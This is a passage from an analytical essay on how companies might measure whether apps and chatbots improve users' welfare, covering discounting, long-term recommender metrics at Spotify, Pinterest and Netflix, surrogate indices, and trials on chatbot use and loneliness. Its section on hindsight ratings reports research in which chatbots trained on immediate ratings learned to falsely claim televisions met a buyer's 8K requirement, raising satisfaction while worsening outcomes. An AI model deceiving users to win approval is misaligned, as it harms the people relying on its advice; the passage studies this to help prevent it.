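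A company could not easily learn his true time preference from his choices either. The economist Irving Fisher thought that poverty makes present needs more pressing, so that impatience is partly a rational response to it. Suppose a company estimated a factor of 0.7 for a user who is short of money and 0.9 for a richer one. If both had the same eleven weeks, the company would record that the app had benefited the poorer user and harmed the richer one. It would do better to let both users decide whether to install the app, and to count the bad weeks in full for both.

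### What Bentham's propinquity implies

Bentham gave weight to a pleasure's propinquity, or nearness in time. Sidgwick criticised this because he thought nearness mattered only where it makes a pleasure more certain. Since Bentham lists certainty separately, reducing a pleasure's value for being distant as well as uncertain counts the same doubt twice, unless there is a further reason for the second reduction.

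Propinquity is still useful for predicting behaviour. A lawmaker trying to deter theft should know that a punishment next week will probably worry people more than the same punishment in ten years. Similarly, a developer should expect users to give too little thought to how they will feel in a few months. But it doesn't follow that those feelings will matter less to them when the time comes. Bentham gives no rate at which value falls with distance, and a hedonist can accept his list without choosing one.

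### Discounting and short-term signals

A company can observe a user's first week long before his eleventh. A low discount factor can seem to solve this practical problem, because the lower the factor, the more V depends on the first week. With a factor of 0.7, the app's first week and its total are both positive, so an early reading gives the right sign. With a factor of 0, V is the pleasure of the first week, and an accurate early reading would predict it perfectly.

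The man still has ten bad weeks, and the early reading fits V better only because V now leaves out most of what the company wanted to predict. Kahneman and colleagues warn that discounting favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits. A company that discounts because later effects are hard to observe will therefore make its worst mistakes about the products for which it most needs a long-term measure.

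Discounting also adds no information about the later weeks. To learn about them, the company could follow some users for eleven weeks and find out which early signs tend to come before a bad tenth week. If users who lose sleep in the first week usually feel worse for months, then after seven days the company could forecast a total of −7 for the man, even though he was enjoying himself, while giving every week a weight of 1.

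## Whether short-term signals can estimate later welfare

If a company could use lost sleep in the first week to predict a bad tenth week, it could estimate its app's effect on people without waiting ten weeks. Companies that recommend podcasts, pictures and films have worked on a similar problem for years, because people often don't come back to the things they are most likely to click on. Their methods are relevant here, although they nearly always predict later use of the product rather than welfare.

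### Adding up later rewards

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a system by giving it a number, the reward, after each action. To make the system take later effects into account, the developer trains it to raise the *return*, which is a discounted sum of the rewards that follow an action:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward and γ is a discount factor. This is the third form of the time-weighted pleasure measure, with a reward in place of pleasure. The reward can be anything the company records, such as a click or a minute of listening.

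Suppose an app can recommend a celebrity interview or a history podcast. Of the people who see the interview, 20% play it, and none of them ever returns to it. Of those who see the history podcast, 10% play it, and they listen again once a week for eight weeks. If each day of listening earns a reward of 1, the interview has an expected return of 0.2. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, the history podcast has an expected return of about 0.61, so the app should recommend it. With a factor of 0.4, the podcast's expected return is only about 0.17, so the app should recommend the interview.

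Recommender systems have used different horizons. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) mentions two earlier systems that applied discount factors (γ) of 0.4 and 0.9 to each successive recommendation. By the rule 1/(1 − γ), the first had a horizon of less than two recommendations and the second had a horizon of ten.

The factor can represent the chance that a user is still there, as with the app that steadily lost users, rather than a judgment that later rewards matter less. Maystre and colleagues interpret it this way in their theory. But real users don't leave at a constant rate, so for their own system at Spotify they dropped the factor, counted each of the next 60 days equally, and ignored everything after that. They chose 60 days because it is long enough for a listening habit to show and short enough to measure in an experiment.

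The effect of one recommendation on everything a person later listens to is hard to measure, even over 60 days. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects someone's health over a lifetime. Companies therefore look for narrower or earlier measures.

### What Spotify, Pinterest and Netflix predict

The narrower quantity at Spotify is how often a listener returns to the podcast the app recommended. Maystre and colleagues score each podcast as

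score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected return days)

The return days are estimated from the records of people with various tastes who discovered the podcast more than 60 days ago. The interview scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the history podcast scores 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

A podcast that came out last week has no long-term listening records. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) address this by using complete 60-day records for older podcasts to learn how the first days of listening relate to the rest. As listeners try a new podcast, the system forecasts on how many days they will listen to it, estimates how uncertain that forecast is, and updates both daily. On Spotify's data, forecasts were fairly accurate after ten days. Whether people came back the day after they discovered a podcast was a poor guide, and in simulations based on real listening records, a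 system that relied on this signal never got much better at choosing podcasts. The full method also lost most of its advantage when the researchers removed what it had learned from older podcasts, so the value of early listening data depended largely on having complete records for similar podcasts.

Pinterest, where people browse and save pictures, searched more widely for early signals. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the researchers looked for behaviour that came before this increase. They built a model from 174 basic measures and combinations of them. Given one person who would increase their use this much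 and one who would not, the model picked the right person 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Saving pictures and following long trails of related ones predicted more use later. Clicking and browsing lightly across many topics also did at first, but when the researchers measured these behaviors relative to how many pictures each person saw, light browsing predicted less use. They built a reward from the more reliable signals by adding up saves, downloads and screenshots in the rest of the session, discounting each further step. They also subtracted a penalty for pictures that people opened and closed almost immediately, and gave extra weight to pictures that led someone to a new interest.

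Netflix puts its long-term aims into the weights on its training examples. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a language model that reads a member's viewing history as text and ranks the whole catalogue. Separate models score each past viewing by how strongly such viewings go with returning to Netflix, exploring more of the catalogue, or continued use. If ℓᵢ is the ranker's error on example i and ωᵢ is the weight from these scores, training reduces

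L = Σᵢ ωᵢ · ℓᵢ

so the ranker works hardest at predicting the viewings that tend to come before people stay. Some of the weights serve business aims instead, such as a balance between films and games.

All three companies tested their methods by assigning users at random to the new system or the old one.

| Method | What it aims to raise | Test | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify, expected return days | days with the podcast over 60 days | one recommendation, followed for 60 days | minutes with that podcast +81% |
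| The same, for a whole row of podcasts | as above | nine weeks | all podcast listening in week eight +1.7% |
| Spotify, forecasts from early listening | as above | two months | 60-day minutes per recommendation: new podcasts over +50%, all podcasts over +10% |
| Pinterest, reward for deeper sessions | later use of Pinterest | three to four weeks | sessions with a save, search or similar action +0.36%; weekly users +0.1% |
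| Netflix, weighted examples | return and continued use | four weeks | main online metric +0.006% |

The percentages have very different bases. The 81% applies to minutes spent on a single podcast, among the 63% of users for whom the competing methods did not all choose the same podcast. When the method ranked a whole row of podcasts, total podcast listening rose by 1.7%. The Netflix test compared an entirely new ranker with the old one, so it doesn't show what the weights contributed.

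Still, Spotify's results are good evidence that aiming at later use changes what a system recommends. In the first test, people who got recommendations from the new method tried fewer of the suggested podcasts but spent much more time listening to them over the next two months. A company that judged the test by first listens would have rejected the new method.

### When an early signal can stand in for a later outcome

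In medical research, a *surrogate* is an early sign that stands in for a later outcome. A trial of a heart drug may measure blood pressure instead of heart attacks, which take years to happen. This works only if the drug's whole effect on heart attacks shows up in blood pressure. A drug that lowered blood pressure but also damaged the heart could pass the trial and still cause deaths.

For an app, the corresponding condition is that among people who started out alike and now show the same early signals, the version of the app they used makes no difference to the later outcome. The relation between signals and outcome must also stay the same when the product changes, because the company learned it from people who used an older version.

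In 2019 the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several early signals into one forecast, called a *surrogate index*. Suppose a chatbot company has asked past users about their average mood six months after they joined, on a scale from −5 to +5, and fits this formula to their answers:

index = 1 − 0.4 × (hours of sleep lost per night) + 0.2 × (evenings with friends per week)

The company then gives a new version to a random half of its new users. In the first week, these users lose half an hour more sleep per night than the others and see friends on one fewer evening. Their average index is lower by 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so after one week the company can predict that the new version will lower mood by 0.4 points at six months.

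This prediction could be wrong if, for example, the new version also takes users' side in family quarrels, as the agreeable chatbot did with the man and his brother. The damage may appear only in the fourth month, in which case first-week sleep and evenings out won't reflect it, and the true effect might be −0.9.

The 0.2 in the formula may also partly reflect the effect of mood on evenings out, since people who feel well go out more. A version that nagged people into going out one more evening a week would raise the index by 0.2 but might improve their mood by much less.

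Finally, the meaning of a signal can change. If the next version listens in on evenings with friends and suggests what to say, those evenings will still count in the index, but they may no longer do people as much good. (A system can also change its users in ways that raise its own reward, which a later section discusses.)

Pinterest had a failure of this kind. Wang and colleagues first applied the penalty to any picture that a person closed within a second without going on to save or click anything. Overall results on the home feed improved, so the early figures alone gave no reason to change the cut-off. But longer measurement showed that less regular users were using Pinterest less and returning less often. Half a second was a better cut-off for these users, so the penalty had been treating some of their useful glances as failures. After the researchers set separate cut-offs for regular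 and less regular users, a month-long test no longer showed the decline.

Maystre and colleagues had to assume that someone who discovers a podcast through a banner will later listen as much as someone with similar tastes who searched for it. That assumption could be wrong, since people who search may be keener. When they tested it, their forecasts, which used discoveries from all over the app, almost perfectly matched what people who saw the banner did over the next 60 days.

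That check covers one app and one kind of recommendation, and the rest of the app stayed the same. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), an earlier field experiment at Spotify, found no lasting effect on podcast listening after personalised recommendations stopped. The two results are compatible, because Spotify's later system could keep reminding people of podcasts they had started. But they suggest that some listening habits depend on these reminders. If so, a forecast of return days could fail if another team redesigned the home page.

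### A longer view of the wrong quantity

Even if these forecasts were perfect, they would predict only retention, which is whether and how often people come back, and retention is a form of engagement. Maystre and colleagues write about long-term satisfaction, but their system counts days on which people listen. The proxies that Li and colleagues describe for long-term member satisfaction are returning, exploring and continued use.

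A person can return more and more reliably to something that is making his life worse. Suppose a man returns to an app on three days every week. In the first week, his average mood is 0.1 points lower than it would have been without the app. In the second week it is 0.2 points lower, and so on. If we treat mood as a fair measure of his welfare for now, and count a one-point difference lasting one week as one unit, the totals are as follows.

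| Weeks counted | Days of use | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 12 | −1.0 |
| 8 | 24 | −3.6 |
| 26 | 78 | −35.1 |

Each extra week raises the man's total use of the app and lowers his total welfare. A company that moved from a one-week to a six-month horizon would therefore become more confident that the app was a success, just as the harm became serious. No discount factor would help, because each week would still add to one total and subtract from the other. With a more accurate surrogate, the company would only predict sooner that the man would keep using the app.

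Retention can also underestimate welfare, because people may stop using a system once it has helped them. A student who passes his exam stops using the tutor, and a man whose chatbot helps him make up with his brother may have nothing left to discuss with it.

Retention is often better evidence than a click, though. Someone who has returned to a podcast every week for two months probably likes it, whereas someone who played it once may have liked the title. The inference is strongest for products that people can easily give up and whose effects they can judge for themselves. It is weaker for a companion chatbot, which may be one of the reasons a user is lonely enough to return. (The next section covers experiments on mood and loneliness.)

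### Ratings after the consequences

Developers usually train chatbots on ratings of replies. People have to rate advice before acting on it, so their rating is partly a prediction of how things will turn out, and the chatbot's words can influence that prediction.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens if the rating comes later. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants a product with a particular feature. There are three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see the full list but the shopper can't. The shopper then picks one of the options or none. Liang and colleagues measure how good the result is with a utility, U:

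- U = 0 if the shopper buys nothing
- U = −1 if the product lacks the feature the shopper wanted
- U = (lowest price of any option with the feature) ÷ (price paid), if the product has it

A shopper who pays £800 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs £400 gets 0.5.

Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television, but none of the three available is 8K. If the chatbot falsely claims that one of them is, the shopper buys it and rates the conversation highly, expecting a utility of up to 1 but actually getting −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing, gets 0, and may leave slightly disappointed. The lie therefore earns a higher rating than the truth unless the rating is collected after the television arrives.

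Waiting for a real delivery after every training example is impractical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcome. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper. It chose an option, learned whether the option met the requirement, and then compared two conversations. For comparison, the researchers also collected the same judgements without showing the model any outcome. The chatbots were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each task had 10,000 training examples, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 for testing.

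When the researchers trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, meaning that the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions met an 8K requirement when neither did. When the researchers trained on ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction and utility both rose, and utility ended above zero even if the rater learned only part of the outcome. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. In an online study with human participants, training with hindsight also improved both utility and satisfaction.

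Although both chatbots were trained only on shopping, the one trained with immediate ratings did worse than before training on general tests of truthfulness and related problems, while the one trained with hindsight ratings did better. This makes it less likely that the hindsight chatbot had learned only how to sell televisions.

The method works by separating two expectations that an ordinary rating mixes together:

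immediate value = expected U, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected U, given what a separate model of the world predicts

The chatbot can raise the immediate value by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value, because the simulation of the outcome doesn't use the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can therefore be inaccurate without rewarding the chatbot for deceiving the user.

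But an inaccurate simulation can train a chatbot to give bad advice. If it wrongly predicts that people who cut off a difficult relative are happier a year later, raters will favour a chatbot that honestly recommends doing so. Such errors are much less likely with televisions, because the simulator can look up a television's resolution, but has no similar record of how family quarrels turn out.

The utility in these experiments is also much narrower than welfare. It measures whether a purchase met one requirement at a good price, but the shopper might be happier without a television. Hindsight ratings are more useful to someone who judges benefit by reflective preferences than to a hedonist, but they share a weakness of retrospective endorsement, since the rater can't see what would have happened with different advice.

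### What would make an estimate credible

To find out whether early signals predict welfare, a company first has to measure welfare separately from use. Experience sampling could do this for mood, but it would have to continue after people deleted the app, since usage logs can't show whether they left because they felt better or because the app was making them miserable. Other theories of welfare would require other measures, such as retrospective endorsement or tests of what people can do without the AI.

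The company also has to vary the product at random. Wang and colleagues found that people returned to Pinterest sooner after longer sessions. The median return time was about two hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after sessions of less than five. They note that this doesn't show that longer sessions cause people to return. Keen users might both stay longer and return sooner. Similarly, if lonely people talk to chatbots more, comparing heavy and light users can't show how the chatbot affected them.

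Such an experiment needs many people, but not an impossible number. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d is roughly

n = 16σ²/d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If people's average mood has a standard deviation of 2 points and the company wants to detect a difference of 0.1, it needs about 6,400 people in each group to answer after six months. That is small next to Spotify's tests, which involved tens or hundreds of millions of people. To detect a difference of 0.05, it would need four times as many.

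Assigning individuals at random won't capture effects that spread from one person to another. Zhang and colleagues assume that what the app recommends to one person doesn't affect how another responds, which is reasonable for podcasts but less so for a chatbot that gives advice about other people. If the chatbot persuades a man to stop speaking to his brother, and the brother is in the comparison group, both groups end up worse off and the difference between them shrinks. Denton and colleagues suggest that AI could raise expectations of how fast everyone works, which would affect employees who never use it. A company could reduce this problem by assigning each family or workplace to a single version.

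Finally, the company has to keep checking the forecast, because the relation behind it can change quickly. At Netflix, an extra round of training improved ranking accuracy by 35–50% when the underlying model was new and by about 80% two weeks later, partly because what people watched had changed since the underlying model was trained. We don't know whether the link between first-week sleep and mood at six months would change as fast. To find out, the chatbot company could keep a random group of users on the old version for six months after each major change, survey both groups, and compare the actual difference in mood with the 0.4 points the index predicted. If the actual difference were 0.9, the company would need to find the missing signals and refit the index before using it to judge another version.

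## Experiments on use, satisfaction and later well-being

Researchers can test whether a product makes people's lives better by giving it to a random group of people, or by paying a random group to stop using it. The second method suits products that almost everyone already has. Economists used this method to study Facebook years before anyone used it to study chatbots, and their results suggest how large an effect to expect.

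### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 2,743 Facebook users. Among those willing to leave the site for about $100, they paid a randomly chosen group to stay off it for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This group spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their scores on an index of happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and similar feelings improved by 0.09 standard deviations relative to those of people who stayed, which is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

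The economists also sent people text messages asking how they felt at that moment, which comes much closer to measuring instant utility. Those answers also improved, but not by enough to rule out chance. If benefit is judged by total pleasure, the text messages matter more than the survey, and the experiment is only weak evidence that leaving Facebook helped.

Larger experiments before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 people, found smaller effects. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04. By the formula in the previous section, an experiment needs about 4,400 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.06, but most chatbot studies have had a few hundred. An election is an unusual time to leave social media,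 and the people who left still had friends who were using it.

In *Digital Addiction*, the screen-limit experiment described earlier, Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song also paid some participants to use social media less temporarily, and they kept using it less after the payments stopped. This suggests that use is partly habit, and so a poor guide to what people want. But it doesn't show how pleasant the hours they gave up would have been, which a hedonist would need to know.

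In a 2023 audit of Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked about 800 users to rate posts that Twitter's algorithm had picked to hold their attention, along with recent posts from accounts they followed. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary, political posts that matched people's stated preferences left them more satisfied and with fewer negative emotions than political posts picked for engagement. However, ranking by stated preferences could show people less from the other political side. Participants rated individual posts, so the audit didn't measure how they would have felt after a month with either feed.

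### Relief that lasts an evening

Julian De Freitas, a professor at Harvard Business School, has tested whether chatbots designed to be caring and friendly make people less lonely. In *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, an episode of the podcast *Harvard Thinking*, he says that people feel less lonely after a conversation than before it, and that this happens repeatedly over a week. The loneliest people benefit most. But they don't start the next day less lonely than they started the first.

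Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, replies in the same episode that this pattern suggests an addictive technology, because someone who wakes up lonely again will go back to the chatbot. But temporary relief isn't a bad sign by itself. We don't think less of dinner because we're hungry again the next day. If a chatbot makes a lonely evening more pleasant and changes nothing else, a hedonist should count every such evening as a benefit.

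But the benefit depends on what the chatbot replaces. If a lonely widower would otherwise have joined a choir and made friends there, the chatbot may leave him worse off, and his answers before and after each chat wouldn't show it.

De Freitas says that he tested what the technology can do, and that a company may build it into an app with other incentives. He would like apps to also encourage people to go out and talk to others.

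### Weeks of chatting

Three randomised trials have followed people for longer than a week. None found that talking to a chatbot had a lasting effect on people's general mood, but the trials were designed to answer different questions.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran the longest experiment, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned people to a text version, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also varied whether people chose their own topics or received personal or impersonal daily prompts. After adjusting for time spent chatting, they found that voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users, and that people given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics.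 The coefficients were between 0.03 and 0.04 in size, on a loneliness scale of 1 to 4.

The adjustment is a problem because the version people received affected how long they chatted. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and text users averaged 4.4. Comparing only people who spent equal time therefore means comparing relatively restrained voice users with relatively keen text users, who may have differed in other ways. The study's best-known result is that people who chatted longer each day were lonelier and saw others less, but nobody was assigned to chat longer, so this doesn't show that longer chats were the cause. And because every group used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone more or less lonely. Loneliness fell a little across the groups during the four weeks, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain this.

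Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a single 20-minute conversation about their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it. For high-stakes advice, the figure was still more than 60%.

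The well-being score combined ten questionnaires. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had talked about hobbies. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.04, so there was no clear difference. People whose chatbot knew more about them scored 0.05 higher than others who had discussed a personal problem, but no higher than the hobby group.

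Two readings are not enough to calculate total pleasure. If the gap of 0.09 disappeared within a day, the people with problems to discuss lost about 0.09 units over that day. If it shrank steadily over two weeks, they lost about 0.63, or seven times as much. Everyone in the trial also had a conversation, so we can't tell whether either kind was better than an ordinary evening. The trial covered only one conversation, with harmful advice filtered out, so it provides little evidence about someone who asks for advice every night.

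It does cast doubt on retrospective endorsement. At the follow-up, participants rated how much the advice had made them feel better on a five-point scale, and those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher than those who hadn't. But the difference was just as large among people who had only talked about hobbies and been given suggestions about those. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps people who act on suggestions tend to say that things have improved. Either way, a company couldn't take the higher ratings as evidence that talking through a personal problem had helped.

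### When a chatbot is easier company than a friend

In the third trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks. People felt better after the agreeable conversations but were less satisfied with their real social contact, which they rated 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The three chatbots did not differ in their effect on people's general mood.

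People with the agreeable chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, so the drop in satisfaction doesn't come from isolation. It doesn't seem to come from taking sides either. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with the agreeable chatbot than after a neutral conversation. This is some evidence against the story of the man and his brother, although he talked to his chatbot on most evenings for months rather than once.

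A better explanation is that participants compared other people with the chatbot. In the neutral group, they felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the agreeable group the gap was 0.13, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. A woman who feels immediately understood by a chatbot may start to find it hard work to explain herself to her sister.

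Lower satisfaction could mean that the woman enjoys dinner with her sister less, or only that she now rates the same enjoyment lower, as may have happened to the man with the witty chatbot. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to ask people how they feel during dinner rather than how satisfied they are with their social life. Ibrahim and colleagues also treated satisfaction with social contact as an exploratory measure, so researchers should replicate the result before we rely on it.

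Even so, when 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose the agreeable chatbot as the one they wanted to keep talking to. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the rest to say its advice was the most useful.

Suppose that each of the twelve conversations lasts 20 minutes and feels half a point better with the agreeable chatbot, on a scale from −5 to +5. That adds up to 2 point-hours over three weeks, so if nothing else changes, a hedonist should conclude that the agreeable chatbot is better for people. But suppose they also spend two hours a day with friends and family, 42 hours in all. If that time becomes just 0.05 points less pleasant, the loss outweighs the gain, and no survey in the trial could detect such a small change.

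### Two weeks without an AI assistant

Most people use ChatGPT for work and practical questions, not for company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested whether this kind of use also affects people's social lives. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

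The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for fourteen days and a control group of 319 to stop for one day. The control group's short break made the two groups' experiences more alike, so that participants would be less likely to guess the expected result or to drop out of one group more than the other. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants completed five surveys between the start of the study and the end of the two weeks, short daily questionnaires, and another survey two weeks after the break.

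| Outcome, two weeks off against one day | Difference in standard deviations | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 | yes (p = 0.03) |
| Loneliness, two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 | yes (p = 0.02) |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 | yes |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | no |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | no |
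| Emotional state, two weeks after use resumed | +0.08 | no |

The reduction in loneliness is small, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile during the break and the 43rd or 44th afterwards. Any reduction is surprising, though, because hardly anyone was using ChatGPT as a companion. Some people's comments suggest possible reasons. Without the chatbot, they asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues, and 7.7% mentioned going to people for things they would have asked an AI. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention in conversation. About 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives, and almost the same share noticed an improvement.

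The effect was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used it. If this holds up, a company that looks for harm only among its heaviest daily users will overlook harm to long-term users who spend less time on it each day.

These findings have several limitations. The result for loneliness during the break is only just statistically significant. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the study period, against 74% of the control group, and people who drop out may differ from those who stay. The researchers reweighted their data to allow for this and got similar estimates. About one in five of those who finished the two weeks had used an AI assistant at least once when they weren't supposed to. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who believed that AI makes people lonely might have expected to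 feel better without it. People also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week to join the study, which excluded those who would miss it most.

The effect probably lasted, but the reason is also unclear. Two weeks after the break, the people who had been off AI for longer said they were still using it less than the control group, but among those who shared their usage records, the difference wasn't statistically significant. People may have stayed less lonely because they had changed their habits with AI, or because they had got back in touch with friends.

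The last row matters most for a pleasure measure. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state during the break or afterwards, but the effect may not have been zero. A difference of 0.08 with a p-value of 0.29 implies a 95% interval from about −0.07 to +0.22. Suppose one standard deviation is 2 points on a scale from −5 to +5, and people are awake for 16 hours a day. An effect in this range that lasted for two weeks could then add up to anything between a loss of about 30 units and a gain of about 98. By comparison, the woman who stayed up for three hours with her chatbot gained only 5.5 units, not counting the next day. A difference in mood too small for this experiment to detect could therefore affect the total much more than anything people feel while they are chatting.

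Whether the study shows a benefit depends on the criterion. Someone who counts friendship as a good in itself can already say that the break did participants some good, because they saw more of other people and felt better supported. Participants also reported feeling more competent and autonomous at the follow-up, though not at the end of the break. A hedonist would expect a drop in loneliness to help, but needs better data on mood to tell whether life became more pleasant overall. Perhaps participants felt less lonely but also more frustrated, because their work had become harder.

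### Companions and telling them things

Most evidence about people who use chatbots as companions comes from surveys rather than controlled experiments. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it. These users had lower well-being than the others (coefficient −0.48), and the gap was wider among those who told the chatbot more about themselves. Yet people who used the app more intensively overall had higher well-being.

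Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, an article from the researchers' own university, calls the result on self-disclosure especially striking, because telling other people about yourself tends to go with higher well-being. One explanation is that a chatbot can't confide in you in return. But people may also tell a chatbot more when something is wrong. A man going through a divorce has more to disclose than he did a year earlier, and his well-being would probably be low with or without the app. People with fewer friends were also more likely to use the app for companionship. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, so the headline goes further than the data.

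The same group surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). The first survey had 1,182 respondents and the second had 439. The researchers found no direct link between how people used the app at the start and their well-being a year later, after controlling for well-being at the first survey and use at the second. They did find an indirect link through time spent with others in person. People who used the app more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about +0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.02.

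This association is very small, and causation may run in the other direction. The researchers measured use, time with people and well-being all in the second survey, so unhappy people might have withdrawn from their friends and then turned to the app. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample had also dropped out. The panel is more useful as a test of retention. People who used the app intensively at the start had almost twice the odds of still using it a year later, but their well-being was no better than others' after the same adjustments. These data therefore don't support treating continued use as a sign that the app was good for its users.

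Other long-term studies give mixed results. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared what users of AI companions and other people wrote on Reddit. The companion users came to write more about grief and about other people, which may be healthy, but also more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Online posts don't measure how someone feels all day. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a panel study whose researchers think loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make it worse. They urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, and in one of them more chatbot use did not lead to weaker social connection later. Denton and colleagues, however, cite research suggesting that companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate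 number of social ties.

We know even less about self-control in chatbot use. Researchers at the University of British Columbia analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they might be addicted to chatbots (*Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*). Some felt anxious when they tried to stop, and one kept deleting the app and downloading it again. These posts show that some people use chatbots more than they want to, but not how many. Researchers could find out by repeating the *Digital Addiction* experiment with chatbots and letting a random group of users set limits on their own use.

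### Early feelings and later ones

Four of these studies asked people how they were doing at more than one time.

| Study | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas | less lonely after each chat | no less lonely the next day |
| Luettgau and colleagues | worse after discussing a problem than after discussing hobbies | no clear difference after two to three weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | better after agreeable chats than neutral ones | no difference in general mood, lower satisfaction with social contact |
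| Zhao and colleagues | less lonely without AI, mood not clearly different | still less lonely two weeks after use resumed, mood not clearly different |

In the three studies of chatbot users, differences in mood straight after a conversation didn't last, whether the conversation had cheered people up or brought them down. A developer who chose between two chatbots by asking users how they felt at the end of a conversation would therefore have learned very little about their mood a few weeks later. The longer-lasting differences all concerned users' relationships with other people, such as how lonely they felt or how satisfied they were with their friends.

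The early feelings still count towards total pleasure, but a person who chats for 20 minutes a day spends only about 2% of their waking time on it. A loss of about 0.02 points throughout the rest of their waking day would cancel a gain of 1 point during the chats.

None of the experiments measured instant utility well enough to detect this. Zhao and colleagues came closest, by asking people about their emotional state in eleven daily questionnaires. But one answer a day can't show whether someone had a bad morning and a good evening or an average day. To compare two chatbots properly, researchers would need experience sampling several times a day. A few weeks of sampling spread over a year would be more useful than one continuous month, because people's lives take time to change.

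We also have no randomised evidence about years of use. The longest trial above lasted 28 days, which is too short to show whether chatbot use ends friendships. The effects could fade as people get used to chatbots, or grow as they lose touch with friends. Chatbots have also changed since these trials. Fang, Luettgau and Ibrahim and their colleagues all used versions of GPT-4o from 2024, and in Ibrahim's trial the chatbot forgot each conversation before the next. A chatbot that remembers a user's divorce, job and children might be better company and also harder to stop using.

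Almost all the participants were adults in the United States or Britain. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Someone who talks to one every night from the age of thirteen may never learn what it is like to sort out a quarrel with a friend. Asking adults to stop using ChatGPT for two weeks cannot test for that effect.

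## When an AI system is trained to raise the measure

In the trials described so far, researchers used surveys to find out how chatbots affected people's moods and friendships, and nobody had trained those chatbots to improve the answers. Once a developer does, the answers become weaker evidence, even if users answer as honestly as before.

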